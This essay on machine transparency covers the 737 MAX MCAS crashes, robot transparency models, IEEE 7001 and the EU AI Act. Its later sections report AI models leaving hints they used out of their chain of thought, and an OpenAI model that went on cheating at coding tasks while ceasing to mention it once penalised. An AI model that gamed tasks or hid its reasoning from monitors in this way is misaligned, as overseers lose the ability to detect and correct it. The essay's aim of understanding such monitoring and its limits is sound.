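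Boeing dealt with this using software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in its final report on the aircraft, describes how the design of MCAS changed. The first version acted only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the g-force requirement, and let the system move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

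In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company leave MCAS out of the crew manual and the training material. His email called the system "completely transparent to the flight crew". Skraaning and colleagues take the correspondence as proof that Boeing deliberately chose seeing-through transparency. The company had earlier considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, and then merged it with another system's warning.

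Money was also a motive. According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a badly calibrated left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. In its final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) reconstructs what the pilots faced. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer searched for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain raised it with the trim switch on his control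 column, but a few seconds after he let go, MCAS pushed it down again.

This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board, less than 12 minutes after takeoff.

The cues available to the pilots pointed away from the cause. A wheel beside each pilot's knee turns whenever the tail moves, but on a 737 it also turns by itself in normal flight, when another automatic system adjusts the tail. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have been more helpful, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional extra that Lion Air had not bought.

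After the crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines instructions, and pilots learned that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees just after take-off. The pilots switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, as the instructions required, but they were flying so fast that they couldn't turn the wheel by hand against the force of the air. The flight data show that the motor later came on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The two accidents killed 346 people (Skraaning and colleagues give 364, apparently a misprint).

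Skraaning and colleagues interpret the accidents as a failure of seeing-through design, and think that seeing-into transparency could have helped the pilots greatly. The Indonesian investigators partly agree, since they list the lack of guidance on MCAS among the contributing factors. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, however, the crew faced the same fault and, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the tail motor and landed safely without having heard of MCAS. The Ethiopian crew's airline had received Boeing's instructions, but the crew did not survive. Knowing about MCAS would probably have improved the chances of the Lion Air crew that crashed, but it could not make up for a system that relied on one sensor and activated repeatedly.

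### When invisibility is defensible

Skraaning and colleagues offer electronic stability control in cars as a case where seeing-through design works. It operates as silently as MCAS and, by the estimates they cite, saves thousands of lives a year. The system compares the direction the driver is steering with the way the car is turning. If the car starts to skid, it brakes individual wheels to bring the two back into line. Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason to explain this to the driver while it happens, but they leave open what generally makes a machine suitable for hiding.

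Stability control takes its target from the driver's own steering, so it helps the driver do what they are already trying to do. MCAS took its target from a sensor, and when the sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down while two pilots were trying to pull it up.

Stability control and MCAS also tend to fail in different ways. Stability control draws on several kinds of measurement, including steering angle, wheel speed and the rotation of the car, so designers can have it check them against one another. If the readings don't make sense, the system can switch itself off, leaving the driver with ordinary brakes and steering. US rules require a warning lamp for such a fault. MCAS had nothing to check its one sensor against, and it failed by acting when it should have done nothing.

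The two designs also differ in what they leave to the person. Drivers have no way to brake individual wheels and would have perhaps half a second to do it, so nobody expects them to take over from stability control. Boeing, however, relied on pilots to step in if MCAS went wrong and assumed they would react within about four seconds. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic.

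Designers can therefore reasonably hide a machine if it serves the user's current aim, if no single fault can make it do serious harm before the user overrides it with the normal controls, and if it makes its failures obvious. The case for its safety must also not depend on the user working out what it is doing. If a design relies on the operator as a backup, it must give the operator what they need to do that job.

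The repaired MCAS fits this rule fairly well, though two cases can't establish it. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required the system to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never to push so hard that a pilot can't hold the nose up with the column alone. It also required simulator training for pilots. They still don't notice MCAS in normal flight.

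### Tools that make judgements

Some machines can go wrong without any breakdown for the user to notice. In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler raises this problem for tools that contain neural networks. He starts from an experiment in which Christian Szegedy and his colleagues changed pictures of cars too slightly for a person to see the difference, but a network trained to recognise cars no longer classified them as cars. Szegedy's group searched for such pictures deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often networks err on ordinary ones. Wheeler needs only the weaker claim that networks sometimes classify things differently from the people who use them.

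He later illustrated the worry with a supermarket trolley. Researchers had built one with a handle display that put each product in one of three health categories, and it changed what people bought. Wheeler imagines a version in which a trained network chooses the category and shows it as a colour. A practised shopper would reach for the green products without thinking about the trolley, and would follow the network's mistakes as smoothly as its correct answers. Unlike a loose hammer head, which wobbles in the hand, a wrong green light would give the shopper no sign of the fault.

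The extended mind hypothesis holds that tools can literally be part of a person's mind, and some of its defenders say that a tool qualifies only if the user doesn't notice it. Wheeler also concludes that, on this view, the trolley's mistakes would become the shopper's own unconscious beliefs, and she might be to blame for acting on them. The hypothesis is disputed, but the practical worry remains even if it is false, because the unhealthy food still ends up in the trolley.

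Writing assistants are a real case of the same kind. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested the next words and was set up to favour one side. The posts these people wrote leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. They were often unaware that the assistant was slanted.

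Wheeler looks for a "sweet spot" in which the user is aware of such a tool and able to question it but can carry on with the task without constant interruption. His model is the road sign. A driver looking for Edinburgh Castle sees the sign, turns right and keeps driving, but she can notice if the sign contradicts what she knows of the city.

Wheeler finds a hint of how to build such a device in a study by Kalnikaitė and colleagues, who clipped a scanner to a shopping trolley. Small lights showed how far a product had travelled and whether it was organic, and a face showed how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said the device didn't disturb them, although it slowed them down. Wheeler takes the slowing as a sign that they were ready to assess what it showed, but scanning itself takes time. Better evidence is that shoppers checked more alternatives when the face was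 neutral or unhappy, although this shows them reconsidering their choice of product rather than doubting the scanner.

AI assistants that start work without waiting for a request make the problem more pressing. Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 programmers try three versions of a coding assistant. One waited for instructions. Another offered help unprompted, which made people more efficient but also interrupted their work. The third also offered help unprompted, but showed where in the code it was active and what it was working on. People found it less disruptive than the second and understood better what it was doing. This small study suggests that a machine may sometimes interrupt less if it stays in view.

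### One device at different moments

Andrada and colleagues suggest that designers ask what a person is trying to do at a given moment. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between basic agency, the capacity to act, and strong agency, which includes reflecting on one's own conduct and organising it over time. Seeing-through transparency supports basic agency, and too much seeing-into transparency at the wrong time interferes with it. Strong agency needs seeing-into transparency, because people can't change how they interact with a machine they never think about.

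In their example, a navigation app serves both needs at different times. An app that drew the driver's attention to every change in traffic could be dangerous on the road, but at home she has time to check how accurate its predictions usually are and whether she can set it to avoid motorways.

Pilots also have quiet hours, in the classroom and the simulator, when Boeing could have explained MCAS without adding anything to the cockpit. By taking the system out of the manual and the training, the company hid it at the one time when pilots could have studied it without being distracted from flying. In the air, the Lion Air captain had a shaking column, conflicting instruments and a nose that kept dropping, and he needed to know within seconds which machine was moving the tail and how to stop it.

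## Access: what the machine reports, and whether the report is faithful

The information the Lion Air captain needed was on board. A flight control computer was sending the commands that moved the tail, and the flight recorder stored the movements, which let investigators later work out what MCAS had done. But no cockpit display showed that MCAS was active.

Light comes through a clean window unless something blocks it, and the viewer can look wherever she likes, but a machine's inner state stays hidden until someone chooses which facts to report, how to encode them in a form people can perceive, and how to display them. In many cars, for example, the needle of the engine temperature gauge stays in the middle over a wide range of normal temperatures, because small movements worried drivers. The driver can tell that the engine isn't overheating, but not how hot it is.

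### What a robot should report

In *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), Lyons complained that researchers had mostly confined transparency to explanations of a robot's behaviour. Lyons, who worked at the US Air Force's research office, expected one person to supervise several fairly independent robots at once. He sorted what this supervisor needs to know about a robot into four "models".

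The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the broad rules it follows in dealing with people. If the robot can override a human order, its users should know beforehand when and why it might do so. The task model covers the robot's current goal, its progress, its mistakes and how well it can do the job under present conditions.

The analytical model covers how the robot reaches decisions. Lyons imagines a robot that combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to locate emergencies. An operator who knows this can take over more of the navigation by hand after learning that an enemy has compromised the ground sensors. The environment model covers what the robot has registered about the terrain, the weather, hostile forces and the time available. If a threat forces a flying robot to climb, it should report that its sensors work less well at the new height.

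Lyons uses the example of a flying search-and-rescue robot to show what the task model adds. The robot has to locate the emergency, calculate a route, fly there, search for victims, check them for signs of life, notify emergency staff and return to base. At some point it hovers in one place. If its display shows that it is checking for signs of life, the operator has no reason to worry, because the robot needs to stay above one spot to do this. If the display shows that it is returning to base, the hovering suggests a fault. An operator who can see only the aircraft has to guess, as the onlookers did with the small robot R5.

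The robot in this example should also report the limits of its abilities. If it reports that its sensors are worse at detecting signs of life in the mountainous search area, the operator can send a different aircraft or a human search party. If she lets the robot carry on, she knows not to put much weight on a report that it found no survivors.

Lyons also wants information about the human. A teamwork model covers which tasks belong to the robot, which belong to the person and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A human state model covers signs that the person is overloaded, frustrated or tired. Some cars can already detect signs of driver fatigue and intervene. Lyons thinks such a car should show the driver what it has detected. A driver who is wide awake could then see why the car intervened.

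Lyons offers a classification without an experiment to test it, and applying it would take designers a lot of work. A robot can report that its sensors are unreliable in mountains only if someone has measured this or built the robot to check itself. MCAS could not detect that its sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. A display of its "environment model" would have shown the Lion Air crew the same wrong angle, though it would at least have shown them which system was acting on it.

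Lyons suggests using training to teach people what a robot is for and how it makes decisions. These change slowly, so they don't have to appear on a screen during the mission. But the current step of a rescue changes from minute to minute, so only the interface can report it.

### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines agent transparency as how well an interface allows an operator to comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. An agent here is a system that pursues goals with some independence, such as a robot or a program that plans missions.

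Under this definition, the same planning program can be transparent on one screen and opaque on another, and engineers can make it more transparent without changing the program. Publishing its source code would not make it more transparent to a soldier in the field.

The SAT model lists, in three levels, what an interface should show. It combines Endsley's three levels of situation awareness with a way of designing software agents around beliefs, desires and intentions, and with the engineer John Lee's proposal that operators should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance.

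| Level | What the interface shows | An example from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | A dashed line on a map for a proposed route, which becomes solid once the operator confirms it |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | Vehicle icons that vary in opacity according to how well each vehicle suits the mission |
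| 3 | The outcomes it predicts, their likelihood and the uncertainty | A map with shading for different degrees of risk |

Chen and colleagues illustrate level 2 with a design by Kilgore and Voshell, which shows how a display can convey a reason without a written explanation. An operator needs a drone over a target, and the agent recommends one that isn't the closest. On a plain map, this looks like a mistake. The design gives the largest icons to the drones that could arrive soonest and uses opacity to show which ones carry suitable equipment. The closest drone appears large but faint, so the operator can quickly see why the agent didn't choose it.

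Endsley's levels build on one another, because a person can't understand the meaning of something she hasn't noticed. Chen and colleagues don't claim this about their levels, which are types of information that a designer can include or leave out. When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. If a robot proposes that a soldier under fire retreat down a particular street, and predicts a good chance of reaching cover in twenty seconds, the soldier might accept without asking why it rejected the other streets.

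But leaving out the reasons can leave the operator with a worse plan. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper on the model, describes an agent whose plan respects three constraints. The operator may know from intelligence reports that one of them no longer matters. If the interface shows the constraints, she can tell the agent to ignore that one and get a better plan. Otherwise, she may never realise that a better plan exists. How much reasoning to show therefore depends partly on how much relevant information the operator has that the agent lacks.

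The later paper also extends the model to information flowing both ways, which brings it closer to Lyons. One of its examples is the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a group of soldiers. Its display includes what it has registered about the soldiers' actions, so they can notice if it has misread them.

Experiments with operators have since compared displays that include different levels. Designers can also choose from other models. *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compares four that offer guidance on what to disclose about automation, how and when. The SAT levels don't include any check on whether the information is true. A designer could fill level 2 with plausible reasons unrelated to how the agent reached its plan, and the display would still have the right form.

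### Different audiences

People other than operators also need to see into a machine. The recorder on the Lion Air flight was useless to the pilots but essential to the investigators. The engineering body IEEE accounts for these different needs in IEEE 7001-2021, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive. It must also bear on the causes of what the system did and take a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Because the information can come from designers, a manual can provide transparency, just as a display can. Boeing's decision to leave MCAS out of the crew manual would therefore count against the 737 MAX's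 transparency, whatever the cockpit showed.

IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the standard has five levels of transparency for each of five audiences. The table gives the 2021 draft's examples for robots.

| Audience | A basic requirement | A more demanding one |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Answers to "why did you just do that?" |
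| General public and bystanders | The robot identifies itself as a machine | Information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Documents on how the maker checked the design | Source code and the materials needed to repeat the checks |
| Accident investigators | A recording of what happened around the robot | A log of its main decisions and the reasons for them |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management | Complete audit trails |

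Each requirement describes something an assessor can find present or absent, so transparency can be tested, but a system can also do well for one audience and badly for another. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches the first level for just one audience, so Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a product "compliant" without giving its level for each audience would be misleading.

More transparency is not always better. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company that designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company decides that users don't need to be able to ask the robot questions, because it has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds, but that investigators should get a log of its main decisions. A second imagined product, a robot teddy bear that can hold a conversation, shows how transparency can conflict with privacy, since explaining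 what the bear did might reveal something personal about the child who owns it.

The standard's drafters disagreed about whether to prefer a log or an explanation. Most people find a log hard to use. An explanation is easier, but the system has to interpret its own behaviour to produce one, and this may introduce errors that the log didn't contain.

### What European law requires

Winfield and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. Andrada and colleagues criticised the European Commission's expert group for leaving the term undefined, though the group did divide it into traceability, explainability and communication. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is more specific about what some companies must disclose.

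Article 13 of the Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that assess job or loan applicants. These systems must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, such as banks, to interpret their output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*). The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply complete, correct and comprehensible instructions.

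The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe the human oversight arrangements and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

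Most of this concerns performance and limits. The article mentions a system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could probably comply with a machine whose inner workings nobody understands, as long as the bank knows when to rely on it. The article is also written for the bank, so someone whose loan application fails gets nothing from Article 13 itself.

The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit. For AI in products already covered by their own safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

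According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the requirements unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore still be using an exempt credit program in 2030.

### Faithful to what?

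A report can reach the right person, in a form she understands, and still mislead her. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room had gone out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. But the light depended on the electrical signal to the valve, and nothing in the circuit checked the valve's position. No one stopped the leak for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

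The light accurately showed the command but not whether the valve had carried it out. Designers can avoid some errors of this kind by taking a display's contents directly from the thing it describes. The labels on R5's display, for example, lit up in response to the same drives that controlled the robot. A programmer who wrote a separate routine to explain R5's behaviour would have to keep it consistent with the robot's plan, and any mismatch would produce a false explanation.

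Explanations of AI models differ in the same way. With a glass-box model, the model's workings are the explanation. Suppose a bank gives loan applicants two points for each year in their current job, up to five years, and four points for owning a home. It subtracts three points for each payment they missed last year, and lends to anyone with at least six points. An applicant who has been in her job for five years, rents her flat and missed two payments gets 10 − 6 = 4 points, so the bank turns her down. With one missed payment, she would have had seven points and got the loan. This explanation repeats the program's arithmetic, so it is faithful unless someone miscopies it.

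If the bank uses a large neural network, a common way to explain its decision afterwards is to make many small changes to the applicant's data, record how the network's output changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula describes how the network behaves for people very similar to her. It may be wrong about anyone else, and it doesn't describe the steps inside the network.

An explanation of the nine-number network that controls a staircase light can be correct for one situation and still miss the network's rule, which is that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. When both switches are down, raising the first turns the light on, so an explanation fitted to that situation would be that the first switch turns on the light. When the second switch is up, raising the first turns the light off, so an explanation fitted to that situation would be the opposite.

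The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models from the start. She pointed out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere.

Rudin's argument is strongest for problems like credit scoring, where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as income and missed payments, and simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. It is weaker for tasks like translating a novel, which no existing points system can do. An explanation can also omit details without being false, as a street map omits trees, provided the user knows what kind of detail is missing. Users usually don't know this when the explanation is fitted afterwards.

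### How a language model adds

Anyone can ask a language model how it arrived at an answer and get a fluent reply. That reply is another output of the same network, which may produce it without drawing on the computation that led to the answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares such a reply with what researchers found inside the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had built a method called circuit tracing. It replaces parts of the network with an approximation made of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a number close to 36. Researchers can then trace how features influence one another between the question and the answer.

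Researchers found that a language model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the rough total. The other computed only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. If the first path places the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method gives the right answer, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums during training.

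The tracing is also imperfect. Anthropic acknowledges that it captures only part of the model's computation and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Researchers can test a trace by suppressing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as the trace predicts, which they can't do with the model's own description. One addition problem isn't enough to establish how often a model's explanations are wrong.

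### Reasons that the model leaves out

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. These steps are more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards. Each word a language model produces depends partly on the words before it, so the steps it has written can affect its answer, much as a person doing long division relies on the figures already on the page. But some of the steps may have little effect on the answer, and the model may leave out something that affected it a lot.

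In 2025, Anthropic tested for such omissions in its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice exam questions and slipped hints about the answer into some of the prompts. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the experiment, the questions came from two standard collections, MMLU and GPQA, and the hints took six forms. An example is "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is [A]". Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong.

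Suppose a model answers C to a question without a hint, and A when the prompt includes a hint that favours A. The hint probably changed the answer. Anthropic's researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so a few would have changed anyway, but The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that both models tested switched to the hinted answer more often than to a different one.

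| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a hint it had used, on average | 25% | 39% |
| Same, for potentially harmful prompts | 20% | 29% |

The rates also fell on harder questions. This is discouraging, because people would most like to check the reasoning when the question is hard or the behaviour is harmful.

The percentages measure whether the chain of thought mentioned one influence, the hint. A chain that omitted it might still have reported other considerations that affected the answer, so 25% is not the share of Claude's reasoning that was faithful. The test also used questions that the models could often answer without writing anything down. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic's short account of the results, limits its main warning to settings of this kind. If a task is too long for a model to complete without written steps, the model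 has to write down at least some of the reasoning it uses.

The results from 2025 may not apply to newer models. Anthropic has since said in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, that later models no longer use such hints, which would leave this test with little to measure. Independent experimenters have disputed this claim. The written reasoning of newer models could also be harder to monitor, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be easier to check.

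### What an incomplete report is worth

A report can be useful without being complete. Suppose a model relies on an improper hint in 100 out of 1,000 answers, and its written reasoning mentions the hint in 25 of those cases and never mentions a hint that it didn't use. Someone who reads all the reasoning will find 25 answers that she knows are improper, so she can act on them.

Of the 975 answers that didn't mention the hint, 75 (7.7%) still relied on it, which is only slightly below the 10% a reader would have assumed before seeing any answers. It is therefore sensible to take a mention of the hint seriously, but to treat the lack of one as almost no assurance that the hint wasn't used.

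Someone monitoring a model's written reasoning is more likely to notice a behaviour that recurs. If a model has a separate 25% chance of mentioning each hint it uses, it will mention at least one out of ten about 94% of the time. At the same rate, a single disastrous act would go unmentioned 75% of the time. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* similarly concludes that monitoring written reasoning might still help people notice unwanted behaviour, but probably can't be relied on to catch rare catastrophes. The 94% figure is optimistic because it treats the omissions as independent. If a model always leaves out a certain kind of influence, reading more of its reasoning won't help.

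Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model was much better at detecting cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. They then penalised the first model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this pressure, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A company that trains a model to produce reassuring reasoning may therefore remove the evidence it needs to detect cheating.

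People can also check one report against another. If a delivery robot's written explanation for turning back is a low battery, an investigator can look up the battery level in the log. A reading of 80% would show that either the explanation or the sensor was wrong. To find out which, the investigator needs to know how the robot measures its charge and at what level it should turn back.

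## Understanding: why available information may not inform

An engineer who opens the delivery robot's log can see at once that the battery reading does not fit the robot's explanation, but the customer waiting for the parcel could open the same file and learn nothing. Getting from a display to a sound judgement takes several steps, and any of them can fail.

Suppose the relevant line of the log is "SOC 80 RTB". The customer has to notice it among several thousand others. She then has to interpret it by finding out that SOC means state of charge and RTB means return to base. She now knows that the robot went back with its battery at 80%, but not that this was odd. To see that, she needs a mental model in which the robot gives up on a delivery only when its charge is low, say below 20%. She still has to judge whether to believe the reading or the explanation, and decide what to do.

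The operators at Three Mile Island noticed that the valve light had gone out but misinterpreted it. The person who treats a thermostat like a tap reads the dial correctly but has the wrong mental model of how the thermostat works. A person with an accurate model can still judge badly, for example by overruling a forecast that is usually better than her own. These faults need different remedies. Larger type would help a customer who overlooked the line in the log, but not one who doesn't know when the robot should turn back.

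We therefore can't tell whether a machine is transparent by examining only the machine and its display. The log is transparent to an engineer who wants to know why the robot came home, but opaque to a customer with the same question. What the machine discloses still limits what anyone can learn from it. If the log left out the battery level, neither of them could check the explanation. Within that limit, how much a person learns depends on what she already knows.

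### Three sources of opacity

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't see how a machine-learning system works. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists them as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and the size or complexity of the model.

Disclosure solves the problem of concealment. If a bank keeps its points system for loans secret, applicants can't tell why it turned them down. Once the bank publishes the rules, anyone who can add and subtract can work out their own score. The bank may have reasons to keep the rules secret, such as preventing applicants from gaming them, but it could still show them to a regulator in confidence.

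Disclosure is only a start when the obstacle is technical illiteracy. If the bank publishes its program as several thousand lines of code, most applicants are no better off until they learn programming, get an explanation in plain language, or find an expert who can read the code for them. Disclosure still helps applicants who cannot read the program, because the expert needs the code.

The third kind of opacity comes from the scale of machine learning and the form of what a machine learns. One of Burrell's examples is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain that an 8 has two loops and a 1 is a single stroke, but the network doesn't divide the task into parts like these. Its builders can read every weight and still be unable to explain to someone else how it recognises a digit, much as Jonas and Kording could see every transistor in their chip and still not explain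 how it worked.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a model can be too large for even a specialist to understand. She could follow any single connection but may never get through all of them. If the company retrains the model every few weeks, a new version may replace it before she finishes. Wood and Rebera call this opacity in practice, and contrast it with opacity in principle, where no human is in a position to understand the system. Some of their reasons for opacity in principle may not be permanent. For example, people may not yet know the mathematics that governs a system, but they could still discover it.

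Publishing the training data doesn't let readers work out what the finished model will be like either. Hatherley and colleagues explain that the result of training is highly sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples.

A commercial credit-scoring network can be opaque in three ways at once: the company conceals it, the applicant couldn't read it even if it were published, and the company's own engineers can't follow it. A court order to publish the network would remove only the concealment.

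### Testing what people understand

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) describes two ways researchers measure whether someone understands a model. They can compare the person's mental model with the real one or, more commonly, ask the person to predict what the model will do in new cases. Neither measure is perfect. Someone could predict a bank's loan decisions fairly well just by noticing that it rejects nearly everybody, and someone who understands the rules could predict wrongly because of an arithmetic mistake.

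Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested 1,000 people on models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants worked out a model's output for a given input and answered "what if" questions about how a small change to the input would affect it. A loan applicant asks such a question when she wonders whether one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose. A glass box can therefore become hard to understand just by getting bigger, even though every step remains visible.

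### A formula for pricing flats

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked whether people who can see how a model works understand it better, and whether they then use it better. They ran four online experiments with 3,800 people and registered their main predictions in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a statistical model. The simple version of the model used two facts about each flat:

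price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A 750-square-foot flat with one bathroom comes to $840,000, which participants saw as $800,000 because the researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000. The complex version kept these terms and added six more, for facts such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula with all its numbers and others saw only the model's prediction, but everyone saw all eight facts about every flat. With one exception, the researchers chose flats for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation of the model differed.

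The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group who had no model. The people with a model practised on ten flats and then assessed twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The version published in 2021 gives these averages for the first ten of the new flats, which had ordinary layouts.

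| | Participants | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate of the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, formula visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, formula visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, formula hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, formula hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
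| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula could predict the model's output far better than anyone else. People who saw the long one did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The researchers had not predicted this and noticed it only when they went back over the data, but the second experiment showed the same pattern. Applying the long formula to a single flat takes eight multiplications, and few people would do them in their heads.

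Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary flats, the model was more accurate on average than the participants, so they would have done best by copying its prediction. In all four groups, participants' estimates differed from it by roughly $150,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected people with the short, visible formula to follow the model more closely than people with the long, hidden one, but found no significant difference.

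The last two flats tested whether participants would catch a large mistake. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short formula gives $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even when few people would use them. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003).

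The other odd flat was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's, but those who saw it estimated the actual selling price less accurately. People with no model did better on this flat than people with one.

A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US median, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they knew there was a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

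Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the flat. In the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants and used only the short formula, half the participants saw a message in red when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again kept people closer to the inflated prices when there was no message, but the difference was no longer significant when the message was shown.

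Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula had correctly guessed the model's high price, and their guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, and this error may have helped them. But in the fourth experiment nobody had to guess the model's prediction, and seeing the formula still did harm, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole cause.

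Distraction is therefore the more likely explanation, although the researchers did not measure where participants looked. The red message also practically stated what the model had got wrong, so it did more than direct attention. For the most extreme flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, some difference remained even with the message, though chance could explain it (p = 0.10).

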